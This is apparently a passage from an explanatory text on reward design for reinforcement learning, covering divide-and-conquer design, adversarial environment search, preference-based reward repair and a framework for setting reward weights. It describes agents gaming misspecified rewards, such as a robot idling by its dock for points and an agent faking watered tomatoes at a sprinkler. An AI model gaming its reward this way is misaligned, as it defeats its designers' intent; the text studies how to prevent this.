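*Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan, 2018) uses the same kind of inference to make the designer's work easier. The designer writes a separate reward function for each training environment, and a program looks for a single reward function that explains them all.

Suppose the intended route in one environment is best whenever the penalty for a step on grass is between two and five times the penalty for a step on dirt. In a second environment, the range is four to nine. A designer who writes a single reward function for both has to find a ratio between four and five, and may go back and forth as each change fixes one route and breaks the other. With a separate function for each environment, the designer can use three in the first and seven in the second. Neither ratio works in both, but the program can infer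 which ratios would have produced both routes.

Ratner and colleagues tested the method on people recruited online. Thirty participants adjusted sliders to set the rewards for routes across five grid worlds, and sixty did the same for a simulated robot arm that had to keep its distance from a person and a vase. Everyone used both methods. Averaged over the two studies, writing separate functions took 51% less time, and participants rated it 85% higher for ease of use. The resulting rewards also led to 70% lower regret in new environments.

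Part of this improvement could have come from the inference program rather than from dividing up the work. Ratner and colleagues therefore also applied the program to the single functions that participants had written for all the environments. This reduced regret, but writing a separate function for each environment still did significantly better in both studies.

Three further studies with 80 people each showed when dividing the work helps. The advantage was clearest when each environment contained three or four of the five types of terrain. With all five, participants still had to consider every trade-off at once, and with two, the problem was easy by either method. The time saved was significant with five environments but not with three, seven or nine.

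Participants could see the best route under their current rewards, which a planner found for them, so they didn't have to calculate any returns. They could also see the route they were supposed to produce. Ratner and colleagues acknowledge that this is unlike real design, where people have to decide for themselves what good behaviour looks like.

The designer also chooses the training environments, and easy ones can hide faults in the reward function. In a method proposed by He and Dragan, a program searches for environments where the current reward function is likely to lead to bad behaviour and shows them to the designer during development. They tested the method in a simplified driving task, where it improved the car's behaviour in new environments more quickly. In Hungry Thirsty, such a search ought to pick layouts with the food and water in opposite corners.

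### Repairing a reward function after training

*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* keeps the written reward function and adds a learned correction to it. The method needs a *reference policy*, which can be a simple rule or an older policy and doesn't have to be good. It repeats four steps:

1. Train an agent on the current reward function.
2. Collect trajectories from this agent and from the reference policy.
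3. Ask a person which trajectory in each pair is better.
4. Adjust the correction to fit the answers.

More than one correction can fit the person's answers. The robot that earns 1 for each step beside its dock and 10 for docking can earn 200 by waiting through a 200-step run, but the person prefers the run that docks. The program could raise the reward for docking above 200 or lower the reward for waiting. The method favours lowering the reward of the worse trajectory, on the reasoning that most reward hacking comes from rewards that are too generous, often because people misjudge how small rewards add up. It also discourages any correction to pairs that the original function already ranks correctly.

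The researchers tested the method on the traffic, epidemic and insulin tasks from Pan and colleagues' study, and on a small grid world where an agent has to water tomatoes but can make dry ones look watered by standing at a sprinkler. After two corrections, the method did better than every alternative on three of the tasks and matched the best one on traffic. The alternatives included learning a reward function from comparisons alone. The repaired rewards produced better policies than the reference policy on all four tasks, although each result averages only three training runs.

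A formula simulated all the comparisons, choosing between trajectories according to their returns under the true reward, with some random errors. Knox and colleagues found that regret predicts people's choices between short segments better than summed reward does. The repair method partly avoids this mismatch by comparing whole episodes. If two complete episodes start in the same state and the environment is deterministic, the one with the higher return also has the lower regret, so regret and summed reward predict the same choice.

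But whole episodes can be hard for people to judge. An insulin episode has 5,760 steps of five minutes each, so a doctor would have to compare two twenty-day records of a patient's glucose. The simulated judge did not have this difficulty because it could add up the true rewards.

### From objectives to weights

Knox's slides sketch a way to write an aligned reward function. The designer chooses a few variables that distinguish success from failure, then finds a per-step reward for each variable that adds up to the right total over a whole trajectory. For example, a reward of −1 per step adds up to minus the time taken. *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (Shi and Knox, 2026) turns much of this sketch into a procedure for people without special training.

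The designer first lists the task's objectives and asks why each one matters. Avoiding traffic and avoiding roadworks both matter because they save time, so the designer replaces them with "minimize time". The designer then finds a way to measure each remaining objective, such as the trip's duration in seconds.

Next, a program removes redundant variables, using a graph that shows which variables cause which others. The reward function can leave out a variable if it includes all of that variable's direct causes. Suppose a passenger's comfort depends only on how hard the car brakes and how sharply it turns. A reward function that includes both can leave out comfort, which would be harder to measure. Shi and Knox show that a standard network-flow algorithm can find the sufficient set of variables that is easiest to measure.

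This step could reintroduce the problem that the first one removes, because replacing an outcome with its causes can mean rewarding how the agent does the task instead of what it achieves. One of Shi and Knox's examples uses peak acceleration as a measure for avoiding collisions, but penalizing it would also discourage an emergency stop that prevents a collision. Penalizing acceleration at every step would also measure something other than the peak. For the penalties to add up to the peak, the reward would have to penalize only each increase over the highest value so far.

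In the last step, the designer sets the weights by answering questions about invented trajectories. The reward function is a weighted sum of each trajectory's totals, so the questions already compare returns. Suppose only time and money matter, and the designer values a minute at between $0 and $2. The program might offer a choice between a 30-minute trip for $5 and a 20-minute trip for $15. A designer who chooses the slower trip values a minute at less than $1, which halves the range. After five such answers, the range is about 6 cents wide. With more variables, each answer rules out some of the possible weights, and the number of questions needed grows only slightly faster than the number of variables.

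The program never asks a question whose answer already follows from earlier ones, so the answers cannot contradict each other. But it also can't detect a mistake by asking twice. If a designer who values a minute at $1.20 gets the first question wrong, no later answer can raise the estimate above $1.

The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient and the method of designing for one environment at a time have both been tested with people. The papers that introduced inverse reward design and preference-based repair tested them only in simulation. Shi and Knox provide proofs but report no experiments, so it is unclear whether non-experts could identify the right variables or answer the questions reliably.

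### Behaviour that nobody thought to compare

None of these methods can test a strategy that is missing from the comparison. The coefficient covers only the runs that somebody has ranked. Shi and Knox's questions cover only combinations of the variables the designer has chosen, so they leave out any harm those variables don't measure. Inverse reward design makes a robot cautious about unfamiliar states such as lava, but it would give no warning about a new loop through familiar states.

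Preference-based repair is the most likely of these methods to reveal a strategy the designer never imagined, because the trained agent supplies half of the trajectories. But the person giving preferences can reject a strategy only after an agent has found it, and further training may lead to others. On the insulin task, longer training on the repaired reward function eventually made the results worse.

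Designers usually can't list every possible behaviour, since a robot with five actions and 200 steps has about 10¹⁴⁰ possible action sequences. Unless the environment is small enough for value iteration to be practical, they have to rely on a sample, and a reward function can order every pair in the sample correctly and still be wrong. For example, with both corrections, the robot's reward function puts all seven pairs in the right order. But if the robot starts beside a door 40 steps from the dock, leaving through the door has a higher return (−1) than docking (−5).
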